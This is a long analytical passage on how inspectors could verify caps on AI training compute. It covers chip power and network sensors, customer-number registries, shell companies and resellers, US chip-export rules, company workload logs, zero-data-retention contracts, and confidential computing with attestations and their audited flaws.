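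General classifiers would avoid the need to record every job, but they may not work well on other people's workloads. Kimpson fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings and tested both on the new recordings. One missed a hidden training run completely, while the other detected it but also labeled all of the permitted prefill as training. The two laboratories used different equipment settings, which may explain some of these errors.

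Larger training runs are easier to detect in some ways. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on machines with several chips, because the chips have to exchange data. A run big enough to matter would also set off alarms on many chips for a long time. The 100 unaccounted-for chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days, or five million five-second windows on each chip, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could therefore ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that keep causing them. But in Kimpson and colleagues' building-meter simulations, 25 of 200 runs with the strongest disguise would have escaped the test however long it ran.

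### Three ways to account for compute

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use sensors to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done. All three assume that another method, such as rerunning samples, has confirmed the declared jobs.

One way is to count the hours during which chips were active, which takes only simple power meters, and work out how many of those hours the declared jobs explain:

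explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

The error comes from utilization, which ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent depending on the job. Inspectors who assume 50 percent utilization would expect a declared job of 10²³ operations to take about 56,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. An honest customer whose code reaches only 40 percent would use about 69,000, and the extra 14,000 or so would look suspicious. If inspectors assume 40 percent instead, a customer whose code reaches 50 percent could use the 14,000 spare chip-hours for another 2.5 × 10²² undeclared operations. Baker and colleagues would assume high utilization and help inefficient operators reach it, which would catch more cheating but raise more false alarms.

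Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity used:

total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

explained operations = declared operations × allowance for repeated work

The allowance for repeated calculations is necessary because chips often redo a calculation during training when storing the first result would be slower. If the allowance is too generous, an operator can hide work in it.

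Variation in the energy needed for each operation is a bigger problem. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100 chips, depending mostly on how many bits the chip used for each number. Even with 16-bit numbers only, the energy varied from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, because some values take less energy to multiply than others. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations on 16-bit numbers.

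The researchers expressed the uncertainty as the hidden work that could go unnoticed, as a share of the chip's full-speed capacity. When inspectors know only the power draw and the declared number format, the upper limit is 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, a cheating run hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

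Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use would reduce the limit to 34 percent, but only if inspectors also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet determine. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit would fall to 5.9 percent. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result to whole facilities, but a gap of that size at the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example would be far too large for inspectors to verify a cap of 10²⁴ operations from energy readings alone.

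The third way is to match each chip's signals with those expected from the declared jobs:

explained chip-hours = chip-hours whose signals match a declared job

Inspectors can compare a job's signals with the expected ones without estimating utilization or energy per operation. Kimpson's monitor is the closest thing to a test of this method so far. The method fails if the expected signals are wrong, for example because the recording is corrupted or inspectors made it on different hardware. An operator might also finish a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual signals, which would leave time for other computation. Baker and colleagues point out that matching signals could support the chip-hour method, since a change that made a job much more efficient would probably alter its signals.

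For a low cap, that combination looks more promising than estimating operations from energy.

### Simulations and other non-AI jobs

Customers also rent AI chips for weather models, engineering simulations and film rendering. These jobs can use as many chip-hours as a training run, so inspectors have to classify them too.

Both classifiers described above were trained on labeled examples. Rahman and Tajdari's included physics calculations, rendering, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, and Gargiulo and Kulp's forest has a separate label for non-AI work. A real cluster would run many programs that neither study covered. Inspectors could collect more labeled examples if some customers gave them supervised access to their code.

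Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8 percent of the time that non-AI jobs ran. This was correct under the test's rules, which counted the jobs as violations because nobody had declared them. In practice, the operator would have to declare each simulation and record it in advance. A simulation could look like training on a building meter if its calculations repeat about once a second.

Baker and colleagues list several options for non-AI jobs. The customer could move the job to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network, which inspectors could check like any other AI job. Inspectors could rerun parts of a simulation using a procedure designed for it, or classify the job from its code, its data movements or the layout of the cluster. If the job isn't sensitive, the customer can show it to the inspectors.

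The last option would suit a public weather service. A company simulating an unreleased aircraft engine would probably prefer partial reruns on a sealed machine, if someone had developed a procedure for that kind of simulation. For classified work, ordinary processors may be the only choice both sides accept, though many simulations would run much more slowly on them.

### How much detail to record

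More detailed measurements generally reduce errors. A meter on a single chip doesn't pick up cooling equipment or other customers' jobs, so fewer legitimate jobs look suspicious. This also protects customers, because inspectors may respond to each false alarm by asking for the customer's code.

But detailed signals can show much more than the type of workload. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and others in which they reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active.

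Network records are sensitive too. *LLMPrism* (2025) presents a tool that lets a cloud provider use traffic data to reconstruct the timeline of a customer's training run and identify how the customer divided the work among chips. The tool is meant to help the provider find out why jobs slow down, but a rival could use it to learn about a competitor's methods. Encrypted traffic can still reveal information because the timing of messages remains visible. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines how the timing of encrypted replies can help an observer identify the model and the category of the prompt.

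Rahman and Tajdari argue that their once-a-second counter readings preserve privacy because they contain no weights, data or code. The readings do leave these out, but a record of memory use still gives some idea of a model's size.

Inspectors can give up some detail without losing much. Gargiulo and Kulp originally took about ten million readings a second, and reducing this 256-fold hardly affected their classifier. The parties could therefore agree on a sensor that physically can't record faster than the classifier needs. If the recordings also stay in a sealed device that releases only labels, customers have little to fear from routine monitoring. But they remain exposed when an alarm goes off, because inspectors can't tell from a label what caused it and will want to see the recording or the job itself.

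## Customer identities and workload records

A developer can spread one training run over several accounts and cloud companies. If inspectors detect training on 300 chips in one building and 400 in another, they can't tell from power and network readings whether the same customer is renting all of them. They need the operators' records to find out.

Inspectors might ask who is renting so they can add up computing that a customer has split between accounts, or because the rule treats some customers differently, as US export controls do with companies headquartered in China. A compute cap that applies equally to everyone requires knowing only which accounts belong to the same customer. A rule about particular countries or firms requires someone to find out who the customer is and who owns it.

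### Customer numbers instead of names

A registrar independent of the operators and the inspectorate could check each customer's identity once and issue the customer a number. The customer would give this number to every operator it rents from. Operators would report the chip-hours used under each number, and the inspectorate would add them up across operators without seeing customers' names.

Suppose customer 48213 uses 300,000 chip-hours at one operator and 250,000 at each of two others. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Each operator supplies less than half of the 10²⁴ operations that the MIRI draft treaty allows for one model, but together they supply 1.15 × 10²⁴. This total would give the inspectorate a reason to ask whether any of the customer's training runs continued earlier ones, though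 it would not prove a violation.

Under a cap as low as 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to ask this often, because anyone who rents about 960 such chips for 30 days reaches it. Reaching a cap of 10²⁶ in the same time would take 96,000 chips, and very few customers rent that many.

The numbers also have to be hard to trace back to names. If the registrar produced them by running company names through a public scrambling function, inspectors could run every name in a business directory through the same function and look for matches. To prevent this, the registrar would have to mix in a secret key, or hand out random numbers and keep secret the list linking them to names.

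Even if the inspectorate knows a customer only by a random number, the customer becomes easier to identify as records build up under that number. If a customer's rentals jump from 200 chips to 5,000 in the month that a drug company announces a big AI project, the inspectorate can guess who the customer is. Issuing new numbers every year would make this harder, but the registrar would then have to carry each customer's total over to its new number. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the change and continue its run with its total reset to zero.

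### Shell companies and resellers

Customer numbers work only if each customer has just one. A developer could set up five subsidiaries, each with its own directors and bank account, and have each apply for a number. To prevent this, the registrar could issue numbers by ultimate parent company, but it would then have to investigate ownership, which is slow and can fail if the real owner has put someone else's name on the documents.

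Ownership records also don't connect independent groups that choose to train a model together, as the twenty or so participants in Covenant 72B did. Each participant would have honestly obtained its own number.

Resellers can make an operator's customer records misleading. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips and divides them among 200 clients, the operator sees one very large customer that may look like a frontier developer. A client that uses three resellers does not appear under its own number. Inspectors could require resellers to pass on their clients' numbers, but some of those clients are resellers too.

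An intermediary may know little about where its customers' prompts end up. OpenRouter is a service that forwards customers' prompts to companies that host AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenRouter removes ZDR badge from 125 endpoints after leaks* (2026) reports that research using about 2 million prompts found, among other flaws, that some prompts were being passed on to third parties. OpenRouter then removed its privacy label from 125 of its connections and shut off three providers. A customer number attached to the prompts sent to third parties would not have helped an inspector who didn't know which data center they had reached.

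Banks have a similar problem with customers who split deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist apply the term to developers who split or alter workloads to avoid regulation, and propose a way to detect it using what cloud providers can realistically observe. This could catch related jobs that carry different customer numbers. But to catch pieces that run at different cloud companies, the companies would have to pool customers' billing records and technical data about their jobs.

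### What US rules ask operators to find out

Heim and colleagues point out that governments already make private companies check identities for them. Airlines verify passengers and keep records of them, and international anti-money-laundering standards require banks to do the same with account holders.

The United States tried to extend this to cloud computing. The executive order of October 2023 called for a customer-identification program requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in January 2024 but had not finalized it when a later order revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the program never took effect under the 2023 order. The revocation did not affect a January 2021 order that also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

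The proposal would have left out American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to also record and validate domestic customers whose use reached the level of frontier AI. A compute cap would need at least that, because a run counts toward the limit regardless of who owns the developer.

US export controls have since gone further on identity, though only for certain countries. Since January 15, 2026, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has let the agency consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The conditions include checks on customers and on remote access. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users who are located, or have an ultimate parent,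 in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The reference to the ultimate parent matters because a company can rent or buy through a foreign subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain advanced Nvidia chips without the required licenses. BIS (2026) said in guidance dated May 31 that the license requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. A bureau spokesperson told reporters that this had been the rule since 2023.

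A newer rule directly covers chip rentals. It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency collects comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data center starts serving such customers later. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days,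 until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits it uses for each number. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The count covers one data center, or several networked to work as a unit.

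That threshold suits a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large clusters. It would be too high for a cap of 10²⁴ operations, which 760 H100s at 40 percent utilization can reach in less than 40 days. The threshold also applies to each site separately, so a company could rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centers without crossing it. A compute cap would have to add up chips by customer or by model.

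| | What the November 2026 rule involves |
|---|---|
| Find out | Where customers and their ultimate parents have their headquarters, and who owns or controls them directly or indirectly |
| Keep | Records of controlled transactions, for five years under general US export law |
| Hand over | License applications above the threshold; reports on some shipments to US-owned facilities in five countries |

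The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the risk of diversion there as higher than normal and requires a license for advanced chips. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. To rely on this exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is computing. Billing records don't show that, and power sensors may not either, because companies train recommender systems on AI chips, just as they train other models. So even a rule based on nationality can require information about what customers compute.

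### A log of every job

Identity records link a customer to chip-hours, and a workload log describes what the chips did in that time. Dean and Larsen's design, the most detailed public one for such a log, is meant for AI companies that run their own models. It sorts all computing into four types: research and development, external inference for customers, internal inference for the company's own staff and experiments, and monitoring, in which one model checks another's conversations for misuse.

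Every entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the type of work. In a research entry, the user field lists the job's owner, and the data field lists code and datasets. In an inference entry, the user field lists an account key or login, and the data field contains only a count of tokens. One sample entry shows 310 chip-hours on Google's TPU v7 chips, during which a model called m5 processed 41 million tokens for a customer whose account key ends in 7Qx2. The company can look up the customer's name from that key, but an auditor reading the log can't.

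A cloud company could fill in only some of these fields for its tenants.

| Field | Could a cloud operator fill it in for a tenant? | Use in checking a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account, but not the person running the job | Adding up one customer's use; a number is enough |
| Chip type and chip-hours | Yes, from billing | Setting an upper limit on operations |
| Time window | Yes | Comparing the log with power readings |
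| Model | No | Tracing which earlier run a model continues; the name is unnecessary |
| Code and datasets | No | Sample checks of declared training |
| Transcripts | No | Sample checks of declared inference |
| Whether outputs feed into training | No | Counting the attempts used in reinforcement learning |

For a rented data center, customers would have to supply the missing fields. The inspectorate would then rely on statements from the organizations it is supposed to check, and a weather service or an engineering firm would have to document its computing jobs to comply with a rule about AI.

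Dean and Larsen's research entries also have no model field, because the scheme measures how much computing goes into research, regardless of which model comes out. The log's pointers between jobs would help an auditor see whether one run continues another, but to enforce a compute cap, the drafters would still need to add commitments to the model weights.

### From the log to a few percentages

The company first converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, since newer chips do more work per hour. It then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. Research that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Finally, the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

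Dean and Larsen give an example of the result, before and after a company shifts computing away from capabilities research:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with outputs later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
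| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. The second row is there because a company that trains on its customers' conversations gets research value from work it would otherwise report as service.

The public would see these percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, the ratios used to convert between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also publish short descriptions of a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 5 percent of the computing labeled non-capabilities were actually capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 79 percent chance of including some of it. Readers would still have to recognize it from the company's own description.

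The outside auditor who verifies the disclosure needs the log behind it. One internal entry in the sample log is for a model called m6-preview, so anyone who reads the log learns that a successor to m5 already exists. In the public table, that entry would only add 45 chip-hours to a percentage.

A percentage does not show how much computation a company used in total. At the "after" level of 20 percent, a company with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could use 20,000 for capabilities research. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform almost 10²⁵ operations in two weeks, nearly ten times what the MIRI draft allows for one model. Inspectors would therefore have to examine individual jobs to check a compute cap.

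### Customers who don't allow transcripts

Many business customers pay for AI under zero-data-retention contracts. The AI provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that vary by provider (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). A hospital might insist on such a contract before sending patient notes to a model.

For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log omits the transcript but records the account key, chip type, time window, model, token count, and whether the outputs are used for training. When a monitoring model checks one of their conversations, the log also omits the monitor's transcript.

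An auditor can then confirm that someone used the model and how much, but can't see what it was doing. If a third of the customer work ran under such contracts, about 6 percent of the company's computing would have no transcripts in the "before" example, and 17 percent in the "after" example. The second figure is higher than the 15 percent that Dean and Larsen suggest as a limit on capabilities research. So as a company moves chips from research to customers, an auditor has to judge more of its computing from metadata.

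A company that wanted to cheat could open an account through a friendly outside firm, ask for zero retention and have the model do research there. The auditor would then have no transcripts to check. The auditor could look at who pays for the account and who owns the firm, but customer numbers are meant to avoid such identity checks. The checks seem justified for a few very large accounts. Alternatively, a classifier could label each conversation before the provider deletes it, so that only the label goes into the log.

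US prosecutors may soon make these contracts less attractive. Robinson reports that the Justice Department, in a memorandum of December 3, 2026, told them to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did, and whether the company can justify zero data retention. The memorandum creates no new legal duty, but a company that keeps transcripts to satisfy prosecutors will also have them if an inspector asks for them.

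### What the 6 percent figure assumes

Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could limit error to about 6 percent, but the estimate assumes measures beyond the basic scheme of company logs and an outside auditor. They argue that the basic scheme could not verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They reached the estimate by working through possible attacks on the design, without a trial audit. They write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

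If the 6 percent error is a share of all the company's computing, it is large relative to a 15 percent limit. A company could report 15 percent while using 21 percent of its computing for capabilities research, 40 percent more than the rule allows.

Two of the attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most can happen without anyone deliberately lying. In one, the company's research uses computing outside the company, which the company's log doesn't record. In the other, staff classify capabilities research as something else. A team that wants more chips has an incentive to describe its project as safety work, and many projects could honestly be called either safety or capabilities research. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state that they are doing neither of these things.

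They also list deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. To discourage lying, they would start by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later put them in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect that a chief executive who has to sign such a report would want the company's staff to check it thoroughly.

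### The case for disclosure, and the objections

Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on records like these, because a company can break any rule on computing if nobody monitors compliance. For example, if a model must run with a safety monitor, the company can run it without one on hidden chips. If training runs need approval, the company can start one on chips it has reported as serving customers. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

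He adds that delaying large training runs is not enough if research continues. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the company could use them all at once when it got approval. Thieves might also steal the methods before then. Limiting the computing used for research would slow the discovery of better methods, but nobody can check such a limit without a record of how the computing is used.

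Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than the audit. This concession is important for customers' privacy because an inspectorate could receive the auditor's conclusion and publish nothing. Dean and Larsen put more weight on publication, because competitors who can see that one company has slowed down may be willing to follow. Published figures could also harm companies commercially.

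One rival proposal is to restrict how companies use their newest models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use to moving computing away from research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply by Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026), rates limits on research computing as about as good as delays on using new models, or slightly better, and favors combining them if politics allows. Auditors would still need the records under Hubinger's approach, and they would also have to distinguish internal users from customers, who may be doing research for the company.

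AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic to international limits as early as possible, which would require covering many more data centers. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, raises a harder objection about everyone outside the leading companies. The post cites Anthropic's statement that most of its recent models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that is enough for a very capable model, backslashN argues, unmonitored computing could become dangerous much sooner than the planners assumed. Another forum user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the models Anthropic released this year, so the strongest ones may have used more.

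About 8,000 chips of the kind used in the examples above can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40 percent utilization. Logs kept by a handful of AI developers would not cover a cluster of that size at an ordinary cloud company, where the operator has the billing records and its customers have the code.

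## What confidential computing hides and what it can prove

Some processors and AI chips can hide a customer's code and data even from the operator of the machine they run on. Engineers call this confidential computing, and Apple, Meta and Google already use it to offer private AI services. The chips also produce an attestation, which is a signed report of the software they loaded. Inspectors could use attestations as evidence that a data center is running only permitted programs. But the chips would also hide the code and data of a suspicious job from the inspectors.

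### A confidential job, step by step

Suppose the medical software firm from the earlier example rents a server with an AMD processor and Nvidia H100s. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that runs on this kind of hardware and summarizes users' messages without letting Meta read them. The firm's job would go through similar steps.

The firm's software runs in a virtual machine, a section of the server that behaves like a separate computer. The operator creates virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor blocks that access and encrypts the memory with a key that no software can read. The operator sees only scrambled data and, Gloria Z notes, the pattern of memory use. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or an enclave.

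As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint, or measurement, of the software in it. In Meta's system, the measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up instructions. That software then checks the fingerprints of everything it loads later, including the application.

The AI chip, or GPU, is a separate device with its own identity key. The virtual machine requests the GPU's signed report on its software, compares the report with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they differ. If they match, the processor and the GPU exchange data over an encrypted link.

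The firm then must check that it is connected to the right machine. It sends a random number, and the processor returns an attestation that includes the number, the measurement and the fingerprint of an encryption key the virtual machine has just created. The random number shows that the attestation is new, and the key ties it to this connection. The firm checks the attestation's signature against AMD's certificates, so it has to trust AMD, which controls the keys behind them.

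If everything matches, the firm releases the keys to its model, and the hospital sends its encrypted patient notes to the virtual machine. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a Google Cloud service that withholds the encryption keys until the environment passes this check. Customers can have Intel run the check instead of Google.

| Step | Operator sees | Customer sees | Inspector sees |
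|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine starts | Its size, start time and server | Its own software | Nothing, unless the operator reports it |
| Processor encrypts the memory | Scrambled contents and the pattern of use | Its own data | Nothing |
| Processor measures the software | The fingerprint | Whether the fingerprint matches the software it chose | The fingerprint, if someone passes it on |
| Virtual machine checks the GPU and encrypts the link | Timing and volume of scrambled traffic | Whether the GPU is genuine and up to date | The result, if the attestation includes it |
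| Processor signs the attestation | The report | The report | The report, if the rules let inspectors request it |
| Customer releases its keys and the job runs | Chip-hours, power draw and rough measures of chip use | Code, data and results | Whatever the operator shares, and readings from inspectors' own sensors |

The operator therefore keeps its billing records. In Meta's system, staff can also see each GPU's utilization, memory use, temperature and power draw from outside the virtual machine, but only at a time resolution Meta considers safe.

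### Inspectors lose sight of the job too

With confidential computing, the operator may be unable to open a suspicious job when inspectors ask. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which set out the original design of the company's private AI servers, rules out any interface that would let Apple's maintenance staff get around the privacy protections. A treaty or court order would not give the operator a way to decrypt a job that is already running.

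A customer could therefore train a prohibited model inside a confidential virtual machine. If inspectors obtained the attestation, they would see the fingerprint of a private program they had never examined, and they could not learn from it what the program does. They would still have billing records and power sensors, with the errors described earlier.

Inspectors would learn more if the rules allowed only certain programs on the chips, and if those programs recorded or limited what they ran. Inspectors could then study each program in advance and use attestations to confirm that the chips were running it, without reading any customer's data.

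### A program that reports three facts

Gloria Z proposes something like this for inference. The required software would log metadata and computing use for each run and regularly add a summary to a record that nobody could alter unnoticed. The summary might contain only "inference, approved model, N operations".

To justify the word "inference", the program would have no code for changing a model's weights, and the virtual machine would refuse to run anything else. To justify "approved model", the program would make a commitment to the weights as it loaded them and look for a match on a list. It could calculate N from the rule of thumb that inference takes about two operations per active weight for each token, a third of what training takes:

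N = 2 × active weights × tokens

A model with 70 billion active weights that processes a billion tokens would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The summary would not include the prompts or the customer's name.

WhatsApp's system already does parts of this. A filter inside the virtual machine lets out only permitted types of log message, and the measurement covers the filter. Meta also records fingerprints of its models in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, without publishing the models.

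Confidential computing can also help whoever decides which models to approve. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes that a developer load its model and an auditor load the tests into an enclave. The hardware would sign the results for a public registry, and users could later check that the model answering them had passed.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of this kind in August with one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, evaluated the model with unreleased prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. (OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the test.)

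For a compute cap, the program would also have to handle training. It could keep each model's running total, as described earlier, and sign the total along with a commitment to the finished weights.

No such program is ready for use. In a survey of hardware mechanisms, Ansari lists attested proof that training stayed below a threshold as needing more research and development. The survey also cites an assessment that detailed workload checks are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data, although confidential computing is getting closer to making this possible.

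One standard program could serve thousands of customers who only run finished models. Developers who train models often write their own code, so they would need something more flexible. Inspectors could require an approved layer of system software that runs underneath the customer's code and records what it does. But this software would have to identify the code and find the model and data in memory, and Baker and colleagues list how to do that as an open problem if the customer has disguised them.

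### Whether the program obeys the rule

An attestation proves only that the machine is running the expected program, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. If inspectors approved a program with a bug that made it miscount operations, every chip running it would report a wrong total, and its attestation would still be valid.

Inspectors would therefore have to read the source code, then verify that the program on the chip was compiled from it. The best way to verify this is with a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the source and get an identical program. Gloria Z writes that full reproducibility is still unusual, and that it could be especially hard for AI inference software because such software tends to be complex and secret.

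Reviewing code also takes staff time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic jointly approved and ran a test on a confidential H100 server. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, of which only 71 seconds went to transferring the files, running the test and returning the results. At 28 minutes each, approving 1,000 new programs a day at a data center would take each side about 470 hours of staff time a day. Inspectors could review a few standard programs this way, but they could hardly review every customer's own code.

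The pilot also exposed the model's architecture to the outside researcher. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a later system in which each side can upload partly redacted code and test its own work against a mock version of the other side's model or benchmark. This protects trade secrets, but inspectors can't confirm that a program obeys a rule if the relevant lines are redacted.

### Settings outside the measurement

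A program can behave differently depending on its settings, so an attestation is misleading if the measurement leaves them out. The security company Trail of Bits found several such gaps when it audited WhatsApp's system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues from twelve weeks of work, eight of them high severity. The consultancy NCC Group also audited the system and listed 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

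Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two gaps in the measurement that the system's attestation relied on. WhatsApp's system loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the file to load extra code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the server's hardware to the operating system, so a hostile hypervisor could have added fake devices with access to protected memory.

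There were also gaps in how phones checked the attestation. Phones accepted the version number the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could have falsified. The attestation also didn't include a random number from the phone, so someone who broke into one machine once could have reused its attestation indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It did not fix eight minor ones and explained why. It now restricts the settings file, includes the hardware tables in the measurement, checks firmware versions against AMD's signed certificates and puts a random number in every report.

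An operator could exploit similar mistakes in an inspection by starting an approved program with its logging switched off, or by sending inspectors last month's attestation while the chips did something else. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference, has a way to prevent the first. Gloria Z explains that the measurement of Tinfoil's virtual machine covers a configuration file, which is enforced by a small program that runs first. That program also collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report.

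WhatsApp users want their messages to stay private, so they benefit when their phones check the attestation properly. Under a compute cap, the customer may be breaking the rule, possibly with the operator's help, so inspectors would need to run their own checks. They would also need to keep up with newly discovered flaws, which can make a previously trusted firmware version unsafe.

### A second virtual machine on the same hardware

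An attestation covers one virtual machine. The operator's hypervisor could start another on the same server, with a different model and no logging, and the first could not detect it. Gloria Z calls this a gaping hole in the plan, because every declared job could be what the operator says it is while 1 percent of the site's computing went to undeclared jobs. At the 10,000-chip data center in the earlier example, 1 percent is enough to reach the MIRI draft's cap within a year.

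One remedy is to attest the hypervisor as well. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple began running its private AI service in Google's data centers in 2026. Apple lets outsiders verify the operator's software too, from the firmware up. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that the two companies built an open-source version of that software for this purpose. Inspectors could require a hypervisor that starts only approved virtual machines and never gives a GPU to two of them at once.

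Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which would help inspectors account for every chip. Auditors can also examine the procedures around such equipment. For example, Apple published a report, with Ernst & Young as auditor, on its controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute machines (Apple, 2026).

Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, which gives Apple control over its own service. An inspectorate with the same authority over every declared chip would have that control over other people's work, and it could block any program it disliked, even one that stayed within the cap.

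Even with an attested hypervisor, an operator could restart some servers with different software between checks. Inspectors could respond with surprise requests. Suppose 1 percent of the chips are doing hidden work at any moment and can't switch back in time to answer. If inspectors query 300 chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of these. The GPU itself has to answer, since the server's processor could reply while the GPU was busy with something else. Gloria Z suggests asking the GPU for a quick calculation on data it is supposed to have in memory, such as a model's weights.

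### Activity counters

Inspectors could compare the chips' built-in activity counters with the operations in the approved program's log. If a GPU's counters showed twice as much activity as the log, something else would probably be using the GPU.

But detailed performance counters can reveal what a confidential program is computing. The CounterSEVeillance attacks, cited by Gloria Z, recovered secrets from counter readings because the processor's activity depended partly on the data. Nvidia's confidential mode therefore blocks outside access to the GPU's counters, according to Meta.

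An approved program could read the counters from inside the virtual machine and release only an hourly total, or only whether that total matches the log. This would hide the moment-to-moment changes that make counters dangerous. Inspectors would also have to rely on the program and the hypervisor to catch a second virtual machine, since the first can't read counters for work it can't access.

Inspectors might instead use the rougher readings still available, such as power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier in the earlier tests needed readings once a second. If operators released readings less often to protect customers, the classifier might no longer detect training.

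Even the volume of encrypted traffic can reveal something about its contents. Some models in WhatsApp's system classify messages, and Meta hides how much data goes to and from them because an observer might otherwise guess the classification. An inspectorate that required safety filters for every prompt would need the same precaution, or the operator could learn which customers were triggering the filters.

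### What the hardware supports in 2026

Customers can already rent confidential GPUs. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala reported that Google's service for pooling confidential data fully supported Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Confidential servers with the RTX PRO 6000, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation, were in preview. Apple's service in Google's data centers also uses Blackwell chips. Google runs its own private AI service on its TPU chips, according to eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI*.

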